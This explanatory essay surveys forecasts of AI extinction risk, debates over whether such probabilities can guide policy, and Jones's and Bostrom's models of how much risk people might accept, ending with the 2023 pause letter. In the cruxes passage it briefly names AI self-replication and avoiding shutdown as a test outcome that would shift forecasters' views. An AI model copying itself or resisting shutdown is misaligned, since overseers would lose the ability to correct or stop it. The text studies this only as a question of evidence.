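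The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. Extinction included any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. For a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.13 percent and 12 percent. Only about 30 AI experts answered these questions, compared with 88 superforecasters. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter putting the extinction risk at 0.25 percent or less and another quarter putting it at 12 percent or more.

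In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute reported that few people changed their minds over months of discussion, even among the most active participants and even though they could earn money by persuading others. The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. Temperament explains some of the disagreement, since people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and pandemics.

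Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought. If they had weighed the evidence impartially, they should have moved towards each other. Looking for confirmation is easier when no result will arrive soon enough to prove anyone wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was. An advocate who makes this mistake while speaking for others will misreport what they believe, even if she is right about AI.

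The format may also have been at fault. One participant commented on the announcement that they had never changed their mind in a slow comment thread and had wanted to set up calls. Other commenters cited the full report, which shows that about half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. It also shows that 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The experts were therefore a poor sample of people who work on AI, and their 3 percent estimate partly reflects who was willing to spend months on such a project.

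### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

Alexander suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments for AI risk. The institute's next study, in April and May 2023, gave a smaller group more time to understand them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, calls the study an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The researchers picked eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament and had argued well. They also picked eleven people they expected to put the risk of an AI catastrophe above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, suggested some of the worried participants.

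The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the median worried participant spent 31. They argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side in which they had to summarise each other's views. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined such a catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse in population or output lasting at least a million years.

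| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The discussions contributed little even to this small change. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three said they did so because governments and the public were starting to respond to AI after the release of GPT-4. One of them went from 60 percent to 30 percent, partly because of "a public statement by most of the leading figures". This was probably the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which came out the day before the project ended. If so, the warning helped lower that participant's estimate because it made a response more likely.

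Both sides agreed that very capable AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88 percent. But they disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often it would acquire goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The worried group expected that in about 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics expected this in about 2450.

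The groups came much closer when the question covered a thousand years and a longer list of bad outcomes. The sceptics' median for severe harm from AI was 30 percent, and the worried group's was 40 percent. So a large part of their dispute was about when things might go wrong. But a sceptic who doesn't expect trouble for centuries has little reason to accept an expensive treaty now.

The two groups' forecasts started from different views of the world. The sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group with the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The worried group also trusted long theoretical arguments more, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD about guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, also notes that divisions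 over AI persist among people who all want to avoid a catastrophe.

The organisers asked both sides to look for "cruxes", events by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if this happened, and the other side would become less worried if it didn't. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair's estimates only slightly, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

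The study's organisers thought the groups understood each other well. A reader of *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the institute's summary, was less sure, because the sceptics' summary of the worried group's case left out its first point, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. Rosenberg and colleagues also chose participants because they disagreed strongly, and people with more moderate views might change their minds more. Still, the sceptics spent far longer on the question than almost any voter will, so an advocate would struggle to maintain that they disagreed with her because nobody had explained the problem to them.

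### What later results changed

In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute checked the tournament's shorter-term forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers. Both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance of this happening by then, and the experts 8.6 percent. AI systems also beat expectations on the benchmarks MATH (mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (reading long passages). Across these four questions, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the experts 24.6 percent.

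The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects like energy and weapons, so advocates cannot treat this as proof that the worried side was right. People with better short-term forecasting records were also no more or less worried about extinction than people with worse ones. Individual forecasters of both kinds did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

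The results should still lead some sceptics to raise their estimates. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1 percent if AI that could fully replace human labour, or transform the world economy as deeply, arrived by 2070. They had given 0.225 percent without that condition. Someone who doubted that such AI would come in time, and has since seen AI improve faster than she expected, has reason to raise her estimate several times over, to around 1 percent, though that is still far below 20 percent.

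Larger surveys have not settled the matter either. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median answer was a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly bad, though one version of the question had a median of 10 percent. Each respondent received two of the four versions, so the 5 percent doesn't depend on a single wording. But Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that critics questioned how the questions were framed and who had chosen to answer.

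A team at University College London later asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what they worried about. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, says the answers told "a very different story" from the headlines about doom. The two surveys may be compatible, since a researcher may put the probability of extinction at 5 percent when asked for a number but name something else when asked what worries her most. A campaigner could accurately quote the first answer and a critic the second.

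The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports on a September 2026 survey in which most of the national security experts surveyed thought the risk of an AI catastrophe was at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, supported the survey. The answers depend both on how likely respondents think a catastrophe is and on how much risk they will accept, so people who agree about the likelihood can still answer differently.

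### Whether such numbers can justify a policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should ignore these estimates. They start from the principle that a state can't legitimately limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A minister who restricts AI because of an estimated 10 percent risk must therefore be able to explain where that figure came from.

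Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can't base an estimate of extinction risk from AI on past cases or established theory. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the past accidents of similar drivers, but there are no past cases of AI wiping out the species that built it. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids without having seen a giant impact, because they have data on thousands of small ones and understand the physics well. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and governments will behave. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

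Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a forecaster's track record, a common reason to trust her judgement, is a poor guide to how well she estimates very small probabilities. One forecaster always knows the true probability of an event. Another is just as good, except that she never gives a figure below 1 percent. When the true chance is one in a million, she is wrong by a factor of ten thousand. This barely affects her overall score, because few of the questions concern very unlikely events and she loses little on each. If the two forecasters answered different questions, it would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another, to show reliably that she was worse. Giving both the same questions cancels most of the luck and reduces the number to roughly a hundred thousand, which is still far too many to collect in practice.

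They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Under one popular scoring rule, a forecaster who calls something impossible and is wrong gets an infinite penalty, while rounding a tiny risk up barely affects her score. Officials may then misread the estimates. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent.

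The institute's own work gives them some support. When its researchers asked the public to estimate the chance of extinction as odds, such as "one in a million", instead of percentages, the estimates fell about a millionfold. A reader pointed this out under the tournament announcement, and an institute employee replied that wording probably had less effect on specialists and superforecasters. That is plausible, but nobody had yet checked.

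Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no one can show that 3 percent is a better estimate than 0.38 percent. But a warning requires only that the risk not be negligible, and even some of the sceptics in the 2023 study thought this risk was large enough. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." In the tournament, experts and superforecasters disagreed about the risk by a factor of eight, but both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers between different dangers.

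Advocates still have to give some reason for thinking the risk isn't negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor ask what we would make of two people who announced an 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years. We would want to see their evidence. An advocate can meet this demand without giving a number, by describing what current systems do and how they might fail. Narayanan and Kapoor praise the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement for being blunt in this way, though they strongly disagree with it.

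Refusing to estimate the risk doesn't keep probabilities out of policy either. A government that declines to restrict AI because nobody can give it a reliable number will do the same as a government that believes the number is low. In a comment on the essay, Aryeh Englander asked how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk, if the risk is so hard to estimate. They want policies that help even if the danger is negligible, and Englander asked whether those policies should also help if it is high.

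Their best answer is that only people who want to restrict others' freedom must justify their estimates. This is a respectable rule, and it protects the public from anyone with a frightening theory. But it's a political principle, and forecasting can't tell us whether to adopt it. Someone who thinks AI companies are exposing her to danger without her consent may want the burden of proof to fall on the companies. She and Narayanan would disagree about who has to prove what, even if they agreed that the estimates were worthless.

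In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus defends numbers for a different reason: they let us keep track of who has been right. This works well for predictions about AI progress, as the Olympiad result showed, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasting of that kind. But it can't work for extinction itself. Numbers are still of some use there, because an advocate who writes "20 percent" lets her readers see how much of her case for a policy rests on that figure.

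### The same policy at different probabilities

Suppose a treaty would remove a tenth of the risk that AI kills everyone. Someone who puts that risk at 0.1 percent, close to the median sceptic's estimate in 2023, would expect the treaty to lower it by 0.01 percentage points. Someone who puts it at 20 percent, like the median worried participant, would expect a reduction of 2 points, 200 times as large.

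Suppose the treaty would also slow medical research and so cause 10 million deaths. This figure is invented, but any strict limit on AI would do some harm of this kind. The table compares these deaths with the expected deaths the treaty would prevent, at 80 million per percentage point of risk. It uses four of the medians from the studies and treats them all as estimates of the probability of extinction.

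| Starting risk | Risk removed | Expected deaths avoided | Worth 10 million lives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (sceptics, 2023, rounded) | 0.01 points | 800,000 | No |
| 0.38% (superforecasters, 2022) | 0.038 points | about 3 million | No |
| 3% (AI experts, 2022) | 0.3 points | 24 million | Yes |
| 20% (worried group, 2023) | 2 points | 160 million | Yes |

The break-even point is a starting risk of 1.25 percent. All four people want to survive, but even if they are all consistent and care equally about everyone's life, two should support the treaty and two should oppose it. If the treaty led to only 50,000 deaths, all four should support it, so agreement is easier to find on measures that do less harm. One sceptic in the 2023 study said that a 1 percent chance of losing most of humanity should prompt the same response as a 25 percent chance. That is reasonable advice about whether to act,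 but how much to give up should depend on the probability.

In real cases, people also disagree about what a treaty would achieve. Someone who puts the risk at 20 percent but thinks the treaty would remove only one two-thousandth of it gains the same 0.01 percentage points as the sceptic, and should vote with him. The 20 percent may also be ambiguous, since some of the worried participants lowered their estimates because they expected governments to regulate AI. An advocate who quotes it as the risk of doing nothing is misusing it, and should ask the participants for a separate estimate of the risk without any new rules.

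Counting future generations would justify the treaty at almost any risk of extinction above zero. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward is enough reason to believe in God. If the sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 percent counts only people now alive, he would be voting for a treaty that would, by his own figures, cause more deaths than it prevents.

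All four people in the table could still sign a warning about AI, since signing one commits them to very little. The two who oppose the treaty would be right to object if the organisers later presented their signatures as support for the treaty.

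## Two models of how much risk a person who wants to live would accept

People who agree on the probability that AI will cause extinction can disagree about whether to develop it, because AI might also help them live longer. The economist Charles Jones and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have each modelled this trade-off. Both find that, on some assumptions, a person who wants to live should accept a one-in-three or greater chance of extinction.

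### Expected years of life

Suppose someone has L years left to live without advanced AI. If AI goes well she will have M years instead, and if it ends in extinction, which has probability p, she will have none. Going ahead gives her (1 − p) × M expected years, and not going ahead gives her L. She gains expected years by going ahead when (1 − p) × M is greater than L, or in other words when

p < 1 − L/M

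The table works this out for three people. The numbers are illustrations, and nobody knows how many years AI would add.

| Years left without AI (L) | Years left if AI goes well (M) | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 44 | about 9% |
| 40 | 80 | 50% |
| 10 | 30 | about 67% |

The first two people are the same age and equally keen to live, but they expect different things from medicine. One should refuse a 20 percent risk of extinction and the other should accept it.

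How much risk a person should accept depends on their age, even if AI would benefit everyone equally. If it would add 20 years to everyone's life, a person with 10 years left should accept a risk of up to 67 percent, and a person with 40 years left only up to 33 percent, because the older person has fewer years to lose. Poor health has the same effect. If a woman of 35 with an incurable illness has two years left, and AI would cure her and leave her with 42, she gains expected years at any risk below 95 percent.

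This calculation treats every year of life as equally good, ignores everyone except the person choosing, and assumes she must go ahead now or never. Jones adds money and the quality of life, and Bostrom adds the option of waiting.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how long a society should run an AI that makes people richer but might kill them all. A later version, *The AI Dilemma*, appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024.

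The society chooses T, the number of years it uses the AI. Each person starts with consumption c₀, the value of the goods and services she uses in a year. The AI makes consumption grow at a yearly rate g, so it reaches c = c₀e^(gT), where e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. Each year of use also brings a probability δ of ending the world, so the chance of surviving all T years is e^(−δT). To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, after which the survivors consume c forever.

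Whether the extra consumption is worth the danger depends on the utility function u(c), which measures how good a year of life is for someone who consumes c. Jones uses a form that is standard in economics:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

Death has a utility of zero, and the constant ū makes being alive better than that. The curvature γ sets how quickly extra consumption loses value. When γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), doubling a person's consumption adds the same amount of utility however rich she already is. When γ is 2, the formula becomes ū − 1/c, so her utility can't rise above ū no matter how much she consumes.

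Jones then calculates v(c), the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. It equals u(c)/(u′(c) × c), where u′(c) is the utility of a little extra consumption. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, and they consume about $40,000 a year, so v is now about 6. Another year of AI brings g in extra growth and an expected loss of life worth δ × v(c). As people get richer, v(c) rises because they have better lives to lose and gain less from extra money. The society should therefore keep using the AI until v(c) reaches g/δ.

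Suppose the AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year and brings a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. Then g/δ is 10, and the society should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. With logarithmic utility, it reaches that point after 40 years, when people are 55 times richer and have accepted a one in three chance that everyone dies. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 percent richer and have accepted a total risk of 4 percent. With γ at 3, the total risk is 2 percent.

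If the yearly risk is 2 percent, g/δ is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the society shouldn't start, whichever of the three curves it uses. Jones says he made up both risk figures, and he offers the model to show what the answer depends on.

Jones points out that rich and poor people should accept different levels of risk. On his figures, with γ at 2 and a yearly risk of 2 percent, the average American should refuse to run the AI at all. But a person who consumes half as much values a year of her life at only 2.5 times her consumption, and she should want to run it for about five years, at a total risk of roughly 10 percent. She should accept more risk because she gets more out of each extra dollar, not because she cares less about living. This assumes that the growth reaches her.

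### Adding longer lives to Jones's model

Jones's richer model lets AI lengthen life as well as raise consumption. Here the danger comes only once, when the society adopts the AI, and δ stands for the probability that everyone dies at that moment. The society should go ahead if δ is below a cutoff, δ*:

δ* = 1 − U₀/U_AI

U₀ is total welfare without the AI, and U_AI is total welfare if the society adopts it and survives. The formula is the earlier inequality with welfare in place of years. When γ is 2, and we set the starting population and consumption to 1, welfare in either case is

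U = ū/(ρ − b + m) − 1/(ρ − b + m + g)

Here ρ is the rate at which the model discounts future welfare, b is the birth rate, m is the yearly death rate, and g is again growth. Jones sets ρ − b at 1 percent, and ū has to be 7 for a year of life to be worth six times consumption. Without AI, growth is 2 percent and the death rate is 1 percent, so life expectancy is 100 years. Welfare is then 7/0.02 − 1/0.04, or 325.

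Raising growth to 10 percent increases welfare only to about 342, so the cutoff is 4.9 percent. If the AI also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy to 200 years, welfare rises to about 458 and the cutoff to 29 percent. The table gives Jones's cutoffs for three curves and also covers a "singularity", in which AI makes consumption infinite at once.

| Curvature γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, lives twice as long |
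|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2 or 3, people should take a far bigger gamble for a second century of life than for unlimited wealth, because in the model extra money soon loses its value while extra years do not. In Jones's words, longer lives and existential risk are "in the same units". So the gamble for longer life should appeal most to someone who cares a great deal about staying alive and only a little about getting richer.

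Jones leaves out safety research, and he notes that it may be best to delay AI while people can still make it safer. Houlden's (2024) *'The AI Dilemma'*, a summary and extension written for effective altruists, models a society that can pause and use the time to reduce the risk. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in his code for calculating the best length of pause. With the code corrected, some pause was best in certain cases.

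### Bostrom's model of when to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only the interests of people now alive when he considers superintelligence, meaning AI that would greatly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. He assumes that the average person has about 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

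With these figures, the simple inequality gives a highest acceptable risk of 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, that limit falls to 33 percent.

Critics of AI companies often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks a risky operation for a fatal heart condition is a better comparison. Someone who declines to play Russian roulette is safe, but everyone alive today will die even if nobody builds superintelligence, and about 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom makes this point in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book argues that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence.

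A heart patient can also wait for a better surgeon, so most of Bostrom's paper is about timing. Each year of waiting exposes the average person to a 2.5 percent chance of dying before superintelligence arrives, and safety research makes the launch less dangerous in the meantime. His formula for the best launch date implies that people should wait until the risk of extinction has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

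In this expression, m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the death rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the threshold is about 19 percent. People who start with a 50 percent risk should wait 9.4 years. Those who start with a 10 percent risk should launch at once, because the ordinary deaths during another year of waiting would outweigh the reduction in risk.

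The answers can change completely if people care less about more distant years. The table shows the best delays in Bostrom's model for a starting risk of 50 percent, first with all years counting equally and then with a discount of 3 percent a year.

| Remaining risk removed each year | All years count equally | Later years discounted at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Wait 29.1 years |
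| 10% | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 11.3 years |
| 50% | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 90% | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.7 years |

In the top row, two people agree that the risk is 50 percent and that safety research won't reduce it, yet one should want superintelligence today and the other should want nobody ever to build it. They differ only in how much they value being alive several centuries from now, which hardly anyone has had a reason to think about.

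In Bostrom's models, long delays are best when the risk starts very high and safety research is slow but still useful. If research is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it achieves almost nothing, waiting usually just means that more people die before the launch. A longer wait also makes sense if ordinary medicine improves. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment, available within five years, that cuts age-related decline by 90 percent. It might then make sense to launch in 50 years, because most people would still be alive and the wait would carry no more risk of death than a ten-year wait does now.

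Bostrom also expects safety researchers to learn fastest once they have a finished system to study. In one scenario, superintelligence is five years away and the starting risk is 20 percent. The best plan is to pause for about nine months once the system exists. If people could also speed up the research that leads to it, they should do so and then pause for 1.3 years, an approach Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They would launch 3.7 years earlier than they otherwise would have.

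He says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and leave people unwilling to pause again when doing so would do more good, or it might push the work towards less careful developers. Readers can easily miss these qualifications. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 445* (2026), under a heading that ended "so we should go for it", though he added that slowing down might make sense at the very end.

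### How much the benefits have to be assumed

Both models assume that AI would bring very large benefits. Jones assumes 10 percent growth, which he says gives AI "the benefit of the doubt", since the American economy has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Bostrom calls 1,400 years a conservative figure because it leaves out more exotic possibilities, such as copying a mind onto a computer. The figure is conservative only for someone who already expects superintelligence to abolish ageing and make the treatment available to everyone.

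Even if a superintelligence that spares us has only a one in ten chance of giving people 1,400 more years, and they otherwise live the usual 40 more years, the average is 176 years and the highest acceptable risk is still 77 percent. If the chance is one in a hundred, the highest acceptable risk is 25 percent. A small chance of an enormous benefit dominates the calculation, as in Pascal's wager. Anyone who distrusts that reasoning when advocates apply it to future generations should distrust it here too.

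Comparing going ahead with never building AI also favors going ahead. A person of 30 might reach very old age through ordinary biotechnology or narrower kinds of AI. That would raise L and lower the risk she should accept, as Bostrom's own example of a medical breakthrough shows.

### Who the average person stands for

Suppose a grandfather has 10 years left to live and his granddaughter has 70, an average of 40. Building AI would carry a 30 percent risk of killing them both, but if they survived, each would live 20 years longer. Their average would rise to 42 expected years, so a planner who maximises the average would build it. But the grandfather would gain 11 expected years while his granddaughter would lose 7, and he can't take the gamble alone because extinction would kill her too.

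Bostrom acknowledges that the best date for superintelligence differs between people, and that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want it sooner. He argues that a society which gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore hurry more. But this depends on who counts as worst off. Someone who thinks that about 70 years make a full life would give more weight to the young, who haven't had theirs yet, and would accept a longer delay. Bostrom considers and rejects this view, on the grounds that old age would be much more attractive in good health.

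An average also doesn't show how a risk is spread across a population. Jones notes that in his model a 10 percent chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Bostrom likewise says in a footnote that his risk figure could stand for the fraction of people who die. Very few people would agree to a launch that was certain to kill 96 percent of humanity, but by that arithmetic it would be acceptable if the survivors lived for 1,400 years each, because the average would rise from 40 years to 56.

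Many people would also refuse the gamble for themselves. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining years or kill them, although under the simple inequality it is an even bet. He accounts for this caution with a curve like Jones's, applied to years of life instead of money. With a curvature taken from health research, the acceptable risk for someone whose remaining years would rise from 40 to 80 falls from 50 percent to about 40 percent. This adjustment is small, and it can't represent a person who would refuse any such gamble.

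In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström suggests asking an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 she would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects that even 1 percent would strike her as absurd. His guess isn't based on a survey, but his own case supports it. At 58, he has fewer years to lose than the average person in Bostrom's model, yet he finds the case for haste abhorrent. Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and he would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree to the risk first.

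Jan Kulveit made a related criticism in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He wrote that the analysis omits the heart patient's own preferences and has a utilitarian planner decide on the operation. Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision and still want someone to set out the trade-offs. This is a fair defence of the paper as advice. But a patient can refuse her own operation after reading the advice, whereas nobody can individually opt out of a launch of superintelligence. Somebody has to decide for people who would answer differently, and we can't use the model to work out who that should be.

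### Counting people who do not exist yet

Bostrom's paper leaves future generations out, which is surprising, since his earlier work did much to persuade AI safety advocates to care about them. Jones includes future people but discounts their welfare. We can see how much this matters by adding them to the simple inequality. Let F be the number of years that future people will live for each person now alive, provided that humanity survives, and let w be the weight we give to one of their years compared with one of ours. Going ahead is now worthwhile when

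p < (M − L)/(M + wF)

If 50 people will live after us for each person alive today, for 80 years each, then F is 4,000. For the person who would go from 40 years to 80, the highest acceptable risk is still 50 percent if we ignore those future people. Giving their years even a hundredth of full weight lowers it to 33 percent, and giving them full weight lowers it to about 1 percent. We are assuming here that humanity would survive without AI, so the acceptable risk would be higher for anyone who expects something else to wipe us out.

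Future people might also benefit from AI, which could reverse the result. If AI doubled their lifespans too, the acceptable risk would return to 50 percent, even with future people given full weight. Jones also tried giving the future more weight in his richer model, by lowering the discount rate in the version with infinite consumption and γ at 2. The cutoff fell from 7.1 to 3.1 percent when AI left life expectancy unchanged, but rose from 30.4 to 91.2 percent when AI doubled it. Part of this rise occurs because he assumes constant birth rates, so longer lives make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, he gets 50 percent.

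Future people give us a strong reason to wait if waiting makes AI safer. Someone born in 2300 loses little if superintelligence arrives in 2080 instead of 2040, whereas people who are old today lose their only chance of it. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile for the sake of future generations if they reduced the risk of extinction.

How much future people should count is disputed. On a person-affecting view, which Bostrom adopts for the paper without endorsing it as the whole truth, what matters is how our choices affect people who exist. On this view, someone who is never born misses nothing, so her absence harms nobody. One critic in the forum discussion replied that if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died, almost any politician would call it a catastrophe, although on the person-affecting view nobody alive would have lost anything.

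Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on people alive today than on future generations, and often leave those generations large debts. Another commenter pointed to falling birth rates. The critic accepted that people care less about the future than about themselves, but said this was very different from not caring whether humanity has a future. That seems right, and it suggests a compromise in which a living person's wish for humanity to continue can count as one of her own interests, whatever we think about the unborn. We would still have to decide how much weight to give that wish, and the 2019 experiments on attitudes to extinction suggest that people differ in how strongly they hold it.

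If advocates of delay count only the living, they rely on an interest that nearly everyone shares, but that interest can favour haste for people who expect a great deal from AI or have little time left. If they also count future people, their case for waiting is usually stronger, but it then depends on a value that many of the people they want to protect hold weakly or not at all. They can still argue for delay on behalf of the living, but they need evidence that the risk is high, that a few years of research would reduce it a lot, or that the promised medicine is unlikely.

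An appeal to survival can therefore support speeding AI up as well as slowing it down. A campaigner may tell a parliamentary committee that it should slow AI down because people want to live, and the woman with two years left could ask it to hurry for the same reason.

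## The 2023 pause letter and the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, invited people to sign a letter demanding a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In October 2025, it invited people to sign a call for a ban on superintelligence. Both demands go further than a warning because they propose a remedy that would bind people who never signed. They also raise the question of whose consent AI developers need, which the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement did not address.

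### Six months without anything stronger than GPT-4

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) called on all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. Labs and independent experts would use it to write shared safety rules that made new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and outside experts would audit the rules. If the labs didn't pause quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium.

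The letter supported this demand with four questions: whether to let machines flood us with propaganda, whether to automate away all jobs including the fulfilling ones, whether to develop nonhuman minds that might replace us, and whether to risk losing control of our civilisation. Only the last two have much to do with survival. The sentence after the questions was "Such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders."

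More than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, had signed the letter by the time Fortune (2023) reported on it on 29 March. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures. The count was unreliable at first because the letter leaked early and somebody maliciously added false names, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The institute also said there that some signatories disagreed with parts of the letter, and that it didn't expect full consensus on the difficult issues.

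The demand was hard to apply as written. "More powerful than GPT-4" could mean trained with more computing power or scoring better on tests, and a new model might exceed GPT-4 on one measure but not the other. The letter also didn't explain why six months would be enough to write and audit rules that met such a high standard.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, writes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that he was wrong to be glad the 2023 letter existed. He found it deeply flawed at the time and didn't sign it. For years, he says, opponents have used the letter to mock anyone who worries about AI, as if they had all wanted a pause in 2023, when most had not. The signatories had no mandate from the public or from other people worried about AI, who still had to answer for the proposal.

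The pause never happened. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), an essay by an opponent of both texts, lists xAI, OpenAI, Google and Meta among the labs that kept releasing more advanced models. Musk had founded xAI the same year he signed the letter. No government imposed the moratorium, but the essayist goes too far in adding that governments offered no enforceable regulation, since the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024.

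### Who the letter wanted to decide

The pause letter complains about unelected tech leaders but gives elected officials a fairly small role. It first calls on the tech leaders themselves to act, and they would then write the safety rules with experts who are also unelected. Governments would step in if the labs refused, and would later set up new regulatory agencies. The letter gives the public no role, although it addresses its four questions to "ourselves". Some of the signatories, such as Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, were themselves unelected tech leaders.

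This order makes some sense for an emergency measure, since only the labs could stop at once and few legislatures can pass a law on a new subject in six months. The letter also cited OpenAI's own suggestion that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit the growth of the computing power they used, and nobody needs a mandate to hold a company to its own words. But the safety rules would have outlasted the pause, and the letter left the labs and the experts to decide how safe is safe enough, which is one of the choices that critics of the shared-survival argument call political.

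Its line about tech leaders does give advocates a good reply when someone asks who elected them, which is that nobody elected the heads of AI companies either. The reply is stronger than it sounds, because an advocate who signs a letter is warning people and proposing a policy, while a company that builds a system it believes might kill everyone is exposing people to that danger whether they agree or not. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, recalls hearing there that "We need to sell the public on AGI", because otherwise people would be angry and stop the company from building it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI about as capable as a person in every area.) If he remembers correctly, some people at OpenAI knew that the public might refuse.

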